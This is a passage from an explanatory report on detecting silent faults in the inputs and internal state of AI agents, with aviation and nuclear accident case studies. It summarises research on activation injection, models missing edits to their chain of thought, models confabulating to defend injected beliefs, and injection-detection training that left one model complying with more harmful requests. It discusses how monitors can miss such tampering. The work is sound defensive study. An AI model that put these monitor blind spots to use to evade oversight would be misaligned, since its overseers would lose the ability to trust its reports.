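|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
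| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, partly because strong injections made the untrained models too incoherent to give a clear answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave a wrong one. Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the calculation that produces the answer.

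The training also harmed the models in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the changes made by training by a tenth kept detection at 100% but raised the score only to 33.2%. Even without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before. A developer could avoid these problems by training a separate classifier on the activations and leaving the model unchanged.

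### Edited reasoning text

A reasoning model's written steps are also part of its state, because it reads them back before it answers. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open models notice edits to these steps. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The researchers used six kinds of edit:

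- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the last half
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing everything
- replacing everything with another model's reasoning on the same problem

The detection tests used four of these edits and left half of the texts unedited, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than guessing when they weren't warned that someone might have edited the text, and usually only slightly better when they were. Even with a warning, the difference from guessing was often too small to be statistically reliable. On two of the three sets of problems, this was true even when half of the reasoning was missing. Asking the models to flag edits while they were still reasoning didn't help.

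The models were also no better at spotting edits to their own reasoning than edits to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to spot odd reasoning, not on familiarity with their own. A paraphrase is therefore hard to catch, because it reads like ordinary reasoning and the model has no copy of the original to compare it with.

The models were better at locating irrelevant inserted steps than other changes. When told that someone had inserted such a step and asked where, they found it in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases on one set of problems. For a deleted or paraphrased step, they were right in less than 10% of cases. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below 50% when the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the steps before it.

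These results cover models available in May 2026 that let researchers supply the reasoning text. Leading commercial models don't allow this, and they might do better. Still, the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning made the kind of change that the tested models missed.

Even when a model encounters a conflict, it may not suspect a fault. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that small models with an overwritten record of their request explained the conflict away.

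### Using the reports in a monitor

A "yes" when the model is asked directly whether its state was altered is the most useful report, if the developer has measured how often the model says yes in clean runs. The developer can ask in a copy of the conversation so the question does not disturb the agent's work. With access to the weights, the monitor can also record the probability of "yes" in the later middle layers. If the model complains about an irrelevant step in its reasoning, the reasoning is worth checking against a stored copy. The model's description of what changed is much weaker evidence. Macar and colleagues recommend treating self-reports in safety-critical settings as an auxiliary signal, not as an authority.

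Suppose something has altered the model's state in 1% of runs. If Opus 4.1 detects 20% of these changes and has a false alarm rate of 3%, the highest rate likely given the clean trials, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. How much a developer can learn from a "no" depends mostly on the detection rate, as the table shows.

| Model and kind of change | Detection rate | Chance of a change after a "no" |
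|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, concept | 20% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, concept | 39% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B after training, similar concept vector | 95.5% | 0.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B after training, random vector | 0% | 1% |

A "no" from the untrained models barely changes the initial 1% probability that their state was altered. A "no" from a trained model is good evidence against the changes it learned to detect, but almost no evidence against others.

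Asking repeatedly helps little when a model consistently misses a particular change. Gemma 3 27B detected the injection of "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, so asking ten times about "monuments" would probably produce ten denials. If each question instead had an independent 20% chance of revealing a change, ten questions would reveal 89% of changes.

Training has also made "no" the model's default answer. The model says "no" when nothing has changed, when the change is too weak or unfamiliar, and when its last layers suppress the signal. A fault could damage the components that produce the report, so the alarm would fail along with the system it monitors. The monitor should therefore run its outside checks on the same schedule whether or not the model reports a problem.

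When a model reports that its state was altered, software outside the model has to respond, for example by stopping the run and restarting from a saved state on different hardware. Rivera and Africa's trained models could detect injections but were still easier to steer, so a developer can't rely on a model to correct for a change it notices.

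## Finding which channel is wrong

Restarting an agent on different hardware helps only if the old hardware caused the fault. A disagreement between two channels shows that there is a fault, but a monitor needs more comparisons to identify which channel is wrong.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has three sources of speed: GPS, the wheel sensor and an inertial unit, which adds up measured accelerations. The monitor compares each pair and fails the check if the two speeds differ by more than 1 km/h. If the true speed is 33 km/h and the wheel sensor reads 3 km/h low, the three speeds are 33, 30 and 33 km/h. Both checks that involve the wheel sensor fail, and the GPS–inertial check passes.

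| Fault | GPS–wheel | GPS–inertial | Wheel–inertial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Wheel sensor | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inertial unit | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two sources, by clearly different amounts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| GPS and wheel sensor, by the same amount | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Engineers call such a table a fault signature matrix. Each single fault leaves a different pattern, so the monitor can identify the bad source as long as there is only one. This amounts to a majority vote among three sources and has the same weakness. If GPS and wheel speed are wrong by the same amount, the pattern matches that of a faulty inertial unit, and the monitor flags the inertial unit even though it is the only correct source.

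### How sure the monitor can be

Suppose the vehicle's software adjusts the wheel sensor to match GPS, and GPS reads 3 km/h low. At a true speed of 33 km/h, GPS and the wheel sensor both read 30 and the inertial unit reads 33. The readings would be the same if the true speed were 30 km/h and the inertial unit read 3 km/h high. Collecting more readings at this speed makes it more certain that the sensors disagree but doesn't favour either explanation.

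The monitor can only weigh the two explanations by how often each kind of fault occurs. If the inertial unit fails on 1% of trips and the shared fault occurs on 0.1%, the chance that the inertial unit is to blame is about

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

With a better inertial unit that fails on only 0.1% of trips, the chance drops to 50%, even though the pattern is the same. Developers rarely know the rate of shared faults well, so the monitor should report both explanations instead of choosing one.

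A passed check can also mislead. Inertial speed drifts, so suppose the developer allows a difference of 4 km/h in the two checks that use it. A wheel sensor that reads 3 km/h low now fails only the GPS–wheel check. If the monitor treats every passed check as proof that both its sources are sound, it will use the other two checks to rule out all three sources, including the faulty one. A safer table has a third entry, "may fail", for checks that respond only weakly to a fault.

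### Leaving out one sensor at a time

Pairwise checks work when sensors measure the same quantity. If they measure different quantities, such as position and heading, the monitor can use a model to relate them. It then runs a bank of estimators that each leave out one sensor, as the filters that identified the faulty satellite did.

If two sensors are bad, every estimator that leaves out only one still uses a bad reading. With ten sensors, leaving out each pair in turn takes 45 estimators instead of 10. *Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Reppa, Polycarpou and Panayiotou, 2016) describes a more general method for multiple faults. Separate modules check overlapping groups of sensors, and another module works out which combinations of faults would explain the alarms.

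Dhyani and colleagues applied this approach to autonomous vessels. In one simulation, a barge on an inland waterway had sensors for satellite position, compass heading and inertial velocity. One estimator used position and heading, and the other used heading and velocity. Comparing each estimator's output with the readings from its two sensors gave four checks.

| Faulty sensor | Position check | Heading check, first estimator | Heading check, second estimator | Velocity check |
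|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Heading | May fail | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Velocity | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Position and heading | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The researchers made the heading sensor fail after 200 seconds and the position sensor after 500. Both heading checks detected the first fault within 0.1 seconds, and the position check detected the second after 0.1 seconds. The faults were at least as large as the average healthy reading, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly the method would catch small errors.

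After 500 seconds, two explanations fitted the pattern: a heading fault alone, or faults in both heading and position. Both include a heading fault, so the monitor could identify that one with confidence, but a position fault was only possible. The position check had passed for 300 seconds while the heading sensor was already faulty, which suggests a second fault. The table does not account for the order of events, and Dhyani and colleagues propose including it in future versions.

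Adding checks doesn't always remove such ambiguity. The full scheme has six checks and also covers a sensor for the vessel's course, the direction it actually moves. In its table, a position fault alone leaves the same pattern as position and course faults together.

The other simulation used a model of a real passenger ferry. The simulated velocity readings froze after 150 seconds, and the monitor detected this 13 seconds later. A frozen reading is correct at first and becomes wrong only as the vessel's motion changes, so the delay depends partly on how the vessel manoeuvres. The monitor flagged the velocity sensor as faulty and the course sensor as possibly faulty. Dhyani and colleagues note that a frozen reading can be hard to distinguish from the readings of a vessel that is stationary or stopping.

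### Active tests

When several explanations fit the readings, the agent can run a test that should give a different result under each one. Such a test can also distinguish a faulty channel from a real change in the world. For example, if a reported share price jumps from $100 to $120, the data service may be wrong or the market may have moved.

| Test | If the channel is faulty | If the world has changed |
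|---|---|---|
| Repeat the query | A one-time fault disappears, but a lasting one remains | The new value remains |
| Change the input and predict the response | The response differs from the prediction | The response matches the prediction |
| Swap the source | The new source gives a different value | The new source gives the same value |
| Take a trusted measurement | It contradicts the channel | It confirms the channel |

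Repeating the query is usually the easiest test, but the result is often inconclusive. If the answer stays at $120, the price may have risen or the service may be repeating an error. If it returns to $100, a one-time fault is likely, although prices can also move back.

Changing a control input can distinguish between explanations that fit the same readings, such as wheelspin and a faulty wheel sensor. If a vehicle on an icy hill has a wheel speed of 40 km/h and a GPS speed of 20 km/h, it can gently reduce motor power. If the wheels are spinning, they should regain their grip, and the two speeds should converge. If the wheel sensor is reading double the true speed, wheel speed will stay at twice GPS speed.

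The same idea can expose databases that ignore misspelled filter names. An agent can filter for a made-up value that no record contains, which should return zero results. If the search returns the whole database, the filter was ignored.

An agent can locate a fault within a channel by swapping out parts of it. For example, if an agent gets a strange result through a wrapper, it can send the same query directly to the API. A correct answer suggests that the wrapper is at fault. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the API, the database behind it, or the query itself.

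Two of these tests could show which source is wrong when GPS and wheel speed both read 30 km/h and the inertial unit reads 33. First, the vehicle stops, so its true speed is zero. If the inertial unit has a constant error of 3 km/h, it still reads 3. If all three sources read zero, the error may grow with speed, and it could be in the inertial unit or in both of the others. The vehicle can then drive the measured 100 metres at the depot with GPS and wheel speed reading 30. The drive takes 12.0 seconds if those readings are right and 10.9 seconds if the inertial reading of 33 is right.

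Active tests can do harm. Braking suddenly in traffic is dangerous, and repeating a payment request may send the payment twice. An agent should prefer tests that only read information and wait to run the others until it can do so safely.

### Finding the failed step in an agent's run

An LLM agent receives information over many steps, so a developer investigating a failed run usually looks for the step where it went wrong. Researchers score methods for finding that step by how often their output matches a reference label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the labeled step's position in the run can explain much of a high score.

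They studied silent failures in τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. To find the decisive step in a failed run, they used replay:

1. Apply the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database and record the final state.
2. Replay the agent's own changes and test, after each one, whether the correct actions can still produce that state.
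3. Label the first change after which they no longer can.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) included an action that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. In one run, for example, it looked up a customer's details and handed the case to a human without changing the reservation. No action had made the goal unreachable in these runs, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end of the run.

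In three groups of runs by Llama agents, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 96%, 88% and 67% of the time. Choosing the step with the most unusual internal activations was right only 12%, 53% and 31% of the time. In the 88% group, 14 of the 34 failures consisted of a single step, so there was only one step to choose. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

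Some methods also score lower because they define the failed step differently from the labels. An LLM judge matched the label in 41% of runs in the 88% group. When told to name the point of giving up if the agent had merely stopped, it matched 85%. The judge still scored below the rule, but most of its original errors came from the difference in definition.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method's accuracy exceeds that of the best rule based on position alone:

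$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}.$$

A method's gain is its accuracy minus the score of the best rule, such as always naming the last step. An accuracy of 80% is therefore a 16-point loss if that rule scores 96%, while an accuracy of 30% is a 14-point gain if the best rule scores 16%. The researchers calculated this gain for published results on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of LLM agents. The table shows each method's accuracy and whether its gain was statistically clear.

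| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, clear gain | 27.6%, clear gain |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, clear gain | 17.2%, no clear gain |
| Best method in the original Who&When paper | 25.4%, no clear gain | 8.6%, below the rule |

Six of the ten published results the researchers checked showed a clear gain, so some methods find information in the runs. But the 58 hand-crafted runs are too few to confirm small gains. The researchers also lacked each method's answers for individual runs, which would have allowed a more sensitive test.

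A run labeled with a single error may also contain others. In TRAIL, another set of agent runs, 81% of the 143 runs had more than one marked error, with an average of four. When only one error is labeled, a method that correctly identifies a different one can score zero.

With silent corruption, the step at which the goal becomes unreachable may not be the step that delivered the wrong value. Suppose a travel agent reads a wrong fare at step 3 and buys a non-refundable ticket at step 9. Replay would lead the developer to step 9, but the faulty channel is the fare service at step 3. To find it, the developer can trace the fare back to the first tool result that contained it, then rerun the task with the correct fare. If the agent now usually succeeds, the wrong fare probably caused the failure. The developer has to run the task several times with each fare because LLM agents can act differently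 on identical inputs.

### What to do before the culprit is known

Finding the bad channel can take longer than the agent can safely wait. Until it finds the channel, the agent should keep to actions that it can undo and that are acceptable under every remaining explanation. The travel agent can reserve a refundable fare instead of buying a non-refundable ticket. The vehicle with speed readings of 30, 30 and 33 can slow down and plan its braking distance for 33. When it judges whether it can cross a junction before another car arrives, the lower reading is the cautious choice, so it should assume 30.

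The agent can also check the conflicting channels against one that is independent of them. For example, the vehicle could estimate its speed from how fast road markings pass its camera, as long as that calculation doesn't use any of the conflicting speeds. If the agent has no independent channel and its decision could do serious harm, it should stop or ask a person.

Software should mark every conclusion that depends on a suspect value. If wheel speed is suspect, so are the distance travelled, the estimated arrival time and any message that gave a customer that time. This requires storing each value's source and time with it. The software should mark conclusions going back to the channel's last trusted check, because the fault may have started long before the alarm. If the vehicle last passed its test on the measured track the previous night, every distance since then is suspect.

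Agents rarely warn users about doubtful values, so the software around the agent should mark these values and stop any irreversible action that depends on them.

If a person has to take over, the handover should include the original readings, the checks that passed and failed, the explanations not yet ruled out, and the results of any active tests. It should also list what the agent has done since the last trusted check. For the vehicle, it might read: "Since 14:05, GPS and wheel speed have read 30 km/h, and inertial speed has read 33 km/h. Either the inertial unit reads high, or GPS and the wheel sensor both read low. All three read zero with the vehicle stopped. The vehicle is parked, and two customers received arrival times based on wheel speed."

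## When cockpit and plant instruments were wrong without warning

A person who takes over from an agent also depends on instruments that can be wrong without warning. Pilots and power-plant operators have dealt with this problem for decades, and their accidents are unusually well documented. Flight recorders store instrument readings and what the crew said, so investigators can often work out what was actually happening, what other evidence the crew had and who noticed it.

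### A height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's reflection from the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left one began giving wrong heights soon after take-off. On the approach it gave a reading of −8 feet, marked as valid. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had signalled an error. It normally cuts thrust for touchdown when the flaps are out and the measured height is below 27 feet, so the false reading made it cut thrust at 2,000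 feet.

| Time | True height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15–10:23 | About 8,400 to 2,000 ft | Landing-gear warnings sound five times, and the captain says "radio altimeter" |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | The autothrottle cuts thrust to idle, and both pilots' displays show "RETARD" |
| 10:24:36 | Above 1,300 ft | The safety pilot, an observer on this training flight, mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agrees |
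| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | The stall warning starts, at 107 knots |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 ft | The crew selects full thrust, but the wings have already stalled |

The crew noticed the faulty left altimeter 71 seconds before the stall warning, but didn't know what depended on it. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, and his display showed the correct height. The pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle would still use the left altimeter.

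The crew could also have noticed the word "RETARD", the falling speed and the rising nose. But air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path, so idle thrust looked right because the aircraft had to slow down and descend anyway. The pilots were also finishing a late landing checklist. When the stall warning came, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back.

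The fault had a long history. Recordings from 1,143 of this aircraft's flights contained 148 wrong radio heights, and pilots had reported few of them. The autothrottle had cut thrust too early on two flights in the two days before the accident. Both crews switched off the automatic systems and landed safely, but did not report the problem because they could not reproduce it on the ground. Mechanics had swapped antennas and computers without finding a cause, and the left altimeter's computer passed its self-test even after the crash.

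Boeing estimated that in 2008 one of the two altimeters gave a wrong height without a failure warning 456 times across its fleet of newer 737s, or about once every 17,500 flight hours. In another 2,075 cases, there was an error message or an altimeter did not work, so about 18% of the faults were silent.

Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004 and concluded that pilots had enough warning to recover. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider an in-flight procedure for this fault. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure that the crew can readily identify from an alert, and this failure produced no alert. Any silent fault presents the same difficulty, because nothing prompts anyone to open the procedure.

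A check for this fault had existed since 2006, when new 737s began to use autothrottle software that allowed the early thrust cut only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use that software. Tests after the accident showed that even the newer software did not always prevent the problem. They also showed that this make of autothrottle acted on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable, so a fault that had been flagged could still go unnoticed.

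An AI agent and its supervisor can also read from different channels. Suppose a warehouse agent orders stock using one copy of a database, while the supervisor's dashboard reads another. If the agent's copy shows 8 boxes instead of 800, the agent orders more, but the supervisor sees 800 and has no reason to step in. The dashboard should show the value the agent actually used next to one from an independent source. This lesson transfers well to agents because software can record which value led to each action, whereas a pilot on final approach has no time to trace which altimeter the engine controls are using.

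### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was returning the plane to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems in flight. David and Sartorius, who both took part in the investigation for the BEA, France's air accident agency, describe it in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

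Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, locking both at the same angle. The flight computers use the angle of attack to keep the aircraft from slowing into a stall. With two sensors stuck, this protection no longer worked, and the display showed the wrong speeds for when it should start.

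At about 4,000 feet, the crew reduced thrust and waited for the protection to activate. The third sensor still worked and eventually triggered the stall warning. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the aircraft had automatically trimmed itself fully nose-up as it slowed. He did not correct the trim by hand, and the nose rose to more than 50 degrees before the aircraft fell.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew never realised that the sensors had frozen. They could have found out by comparing the readings with how the aircraft was flying. A passage from the BEA's report, discussed by NigelOnDraft and vilas (2015) on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, describes how such a test should begin. The crew holds a steady speed, then records all three angles and compares them with the aircraft's attitude (the tilt of its nose and wings). Motion sensors inside the aircraft measure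 attitude, and ice on the outside cannot block them.

Six years later, a crew survived nearly the same fault. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident agency, describes an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. Two of its three angle sensors froze during the climb and kept reading about 4.5 degrees.

That angle was harmless at first, but the angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, the limit dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers responded to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute until the captain pulled back hard on his control stick. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

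The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected the only correct one because it differed too much. A failure message also named the third sensor. The crew confirmed that the airspeed was right by checking it against the pitch and engine power, but found no procedure for their situation.

The aircraft had automatically sent the three angles to the airline's technicians at 8:11. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit connected to the third sensor, if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36, but nothing improved. At 8:52, after looking at the angles, the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the unit connected to one of them at 8:59, and the aircraft flew normally again. Isolating the fault had taken 55 minutes from the start of the dive, and the technicians had had the readings that revealed it for 41 of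 those minutes before they named the right sensors.

Checking each sensor against its own past readings could have revealed the fault faster. Both faulty readings had stayed constant for more than six minutes before the dive, even though the aircraft was climbing and had begun to turn.

Airbus then told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units if the protection activates wrongly, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. The crew doesn't have to know which sensors are bad, because the computers stop using the protection when only one unit is left.

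A developer can give an agent the same kind of fallback. If three sources of share prices disagree, the agent's software can suspend automatic trading without first determining which source is right. The fallback helps only if someone can do the job without the automation. The A321's pilots knew how to fly without the protection, but a company that has let an agent run its purchasing for two years may have nobody who can take over immediately.

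### A light that showed the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed after about ten seconds, when the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted.

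A control room light was on when the control system sent power to open the valve and off when it cut the power. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. The light was working as designed, but a valve can stay open after the power is cut, and the light did not show the valve's position.

Other instruments did give evidence of the leak. The pipe behind the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperatures there. Pressure was rising in the tank that collected the escaping water, but its gauge was on the back of the control panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, so it was hard to pick out any one of them.

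Another instrument misled the operators even though its reading was correct. It showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators normally used this level to judge how much water the whole system held, but steam was escaping from the top of the tank, which made the level rise even as the system lost water. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. At about 6:20, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the valve and had staff close a second valve behind it.

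US regulators afterwards required plants to show the actual position of such valves, either with a sensor on the valve or by detecting flow in the pipe behind it. A command takes effect through wires, motors and moving parts, any of which can fail. Only a signal taken after these parts can reveal their failure. Flow is the better evidence here because the operators needed to know whether water was escaping, and a position sensor can itself stick.

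In much the same way, if an agent's tool returns "success" when it sends a request, the agent learns only that the request was sent, not whether it was carried out.

| Action | What a success message may mean | What shows the actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The mail server accepted it | A reply, or the message in the recipient's inbox |
| Delete a user's access | The request joined a queue | An attempt to log in as that user fails |
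| Install an update | The installer finished | The running program reports the new version |
| Issue a refund | The payment company received the request | The money appears on the customer's statement |

Reading the actual state is often easier in software than at a power plant, where someone has to fit a sensor to a hot, pressurised valve. But the agent may lack permission to read it, or the state may not have changed yet. The sender of an email usually can't look into the recipient's inbox, and a refund may take days to appear. In such cases, the developer can have the agent report "request accepted" instead of "refunded", so the user knows the agent has checked only that the request was accepted.

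The pressuriser level is a less direct parallel for agents. The level really was high, so a second gauge would have supported the same wrong conclusion. An agent that judges a website's health by the number of error reports has the same problem if the site is so broken that nobody can submit one. A monitor can catch this only if its designer has considered when the measurement stops reflecting the condition it is meant to indicate.

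### One sensor and an alert that did not appear

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

The MAX had a new function called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it until they lost control.

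Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* explains that the earlier 737-800 displays the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert too, but a software error made it work only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle display, so it was inactive on about 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, before either crash, and planned to correct it in a later update.

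The pilots had some signs of the fault. The left control column shook to warn of a stall, and their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These signs could have indicated several problems, and none pointed specifically to MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and continued to their destination. The next crew did not get a full account of what had happened.

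A working alert might not have saved either flight. It would have shown that the sensors disagreed, but the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS depended on them. The Ethiopian crew had access to Boeing's new warning about MCAS and switched off the tail motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's redesign compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Like the Airbus procedure, it doesn't require identifying the faulty sensor.

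AI agents are at least as exposed as aircraft to a missing alert. Their software changes more often, and a monitor may depend on a logging option that one customer has switched off. A supervisor who sees no alerts can't tell a healthy agent from one whose monitor isn't running. Unlike an airline, however, a developer can have each installation report daily which alerts are active.

### Alarms without a diagnosis

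Air France flight 447 shows that a sensor failure can end just as badly when an alarm sounds. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's Pitot tubes over the Atlantic, making its airspeed readings unreliable. The autopilot switched itself off with an audible warning. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the two co-pilots at the controls recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed readings but did not carry out the checklist for that problem. One of them pulled the nose up steeply, and the aircraft stalled. The crew either believed the stall warnings were false or took the aircraft's shaking to mean it was flying too fast. The captain was resting, and before he left he had only implied which co-pilot would stand in for him, AeroSafety World (2012) reports.

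The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew had already lost track of what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning came back.

For a developer, this means that an alarm should show which readings it depends on, and that losing those readings should not look like recovery. If an agent's monitor loses its data, it should report "cannot check" instead of going quiet. People also need instructions for responding, which even a clear alarm doesn't provide. The Air France crew had a checklist, but an agent's supervisor usually doesn't have one.

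### Pitch, power and standby instruments

The procedure that the Air France crew did not use lets a pilot fly safely without any airspeed reading. It relies on the physics of level flight, in which lift equals weight:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 S\, C_L.$$

Here $\rho$ is the air density, $V$ the speed and $S$ the wing area. The lift coefficient $C_L$ grows roughly in proportion to $a$, the angle of attack measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift. If weight, density and flap setting stay the same, $V$ is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{a}$.

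For example, suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots with $a$ at 5 degrees. If it flies level with its nose 5 degrees higher, $a$ is 10 degrees and the speed must be about $250/\sqrt{2} = 177$ knots, so an airspeed display that still reads 250 is wrong. Engine power determines whether the aircraft can hold that speed and height.

Instead of doing this calculation in flight, pilots use a handbook that lists the pitch and power for each weight, height and flap setting, and they memorise a safe starting point. On the A330 above 10,000 feet, this is a pitch of 5 degrees with climb thrust. The method is analytical redundancy that a person can carry out in seconds, and it works because neither value comes from the Pitot tubes.

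The check can also show that a suspected instrument is working. The A321 crew confirmed their airspeed this way, which ruled out one explanation for the dive. The main limit is that the figures hold only in steady flight, so a crew whose aircraft is already climbing steeply or stalling has to recover before using them.

Airliners also carry standby instruments, with their own display and, as far as possible, their own sensors and power. When the captain's and first officer's displays disagree, the standby gives a third reading. Its independence matters more than its precision, since even a crude instrument can settle a disagreement of 50 knots. But the standby can be wrong too. On the Air France flight, 44 seconds after the autopilot switched off, the main airspeed display had recovered and showed 216 knots, while the standby had not recovered and showed 121. This is why crews set pitch and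 power first, then use them to judge which display to trust.

### What the supervisor of an agent lacks

Pilots can feel an aircraft shake, hear the engines go quiet and see the trim wheel turn, and these cues don't pass through the faulty sensor. The cues can mislead, as when the Air France crew misread the shaking, but they give pilots a way to check the display. Someone supervising an AI travel agent sees only text, much of it from the agent or its tools. If the fare is wrong, the summary, the receipt and the monthly report will probably all repeat the error.

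Pilots also train for these failures, though not always enough. The rules did not require the Turkish Airlines captain to practise recovering from a stall warning again after he qualified on the aircraft, which the Dutch Safety Board considered inadequate. Few companies rehearse what to do when an agent's data may be wrong, and a supervisor who has never practised is unlikely to do better than an undertrained pilot.

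Supervisors of software agents, on the other hand, usually have more time than pilots. The Turkish crew had 24 seconds between the speed dropping below its target and the stall warning, and they couldn't stop the aircraft in the air while they thought. A supervisor can pause most software agents. A company can stop an agent's purchases at little cost for an hour, about as long as the A321 crew needed to find their fault. The exceptions are agents that control vehicles or machinery, or that trade in fast markets.

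A developer can also build something like the pitch and power table. For the travel agent, it might list the usual range of fares for each route and season, so that a supervisor who doubts the fare service can tell whether $90 for a flight to Tokyo is believable. The entries have to come from a different source than the fare service. They will also be much less precise than a pilot's figures and will need regular updates, because fares, unlike the aerodynamics of a wing, change from month to month.

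## How well people catch silent faults

A table of usual fares helps only if the supervisor thinks to look at it. Accident reports can't show how often people check, because investigators rarely study flights where someone noticed the fault and landed safely. Researchers can plant faults in an experiment and count how many people catch them.

### Complacency

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simulated cockpit with three tasks. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected any that shifted from its normal position. Each ten-minute block contained 16 such malfunctions. When the software missed one, the fault was silent because a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

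For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of these participants and 9 for the rest. For the other half, its reliability alternated between the two levels. The researchers told everyone that the software could fail and that they had to supervise it.

The two groups began with similar detection rates. After the fourth block, participants whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate for those whose software had constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up.

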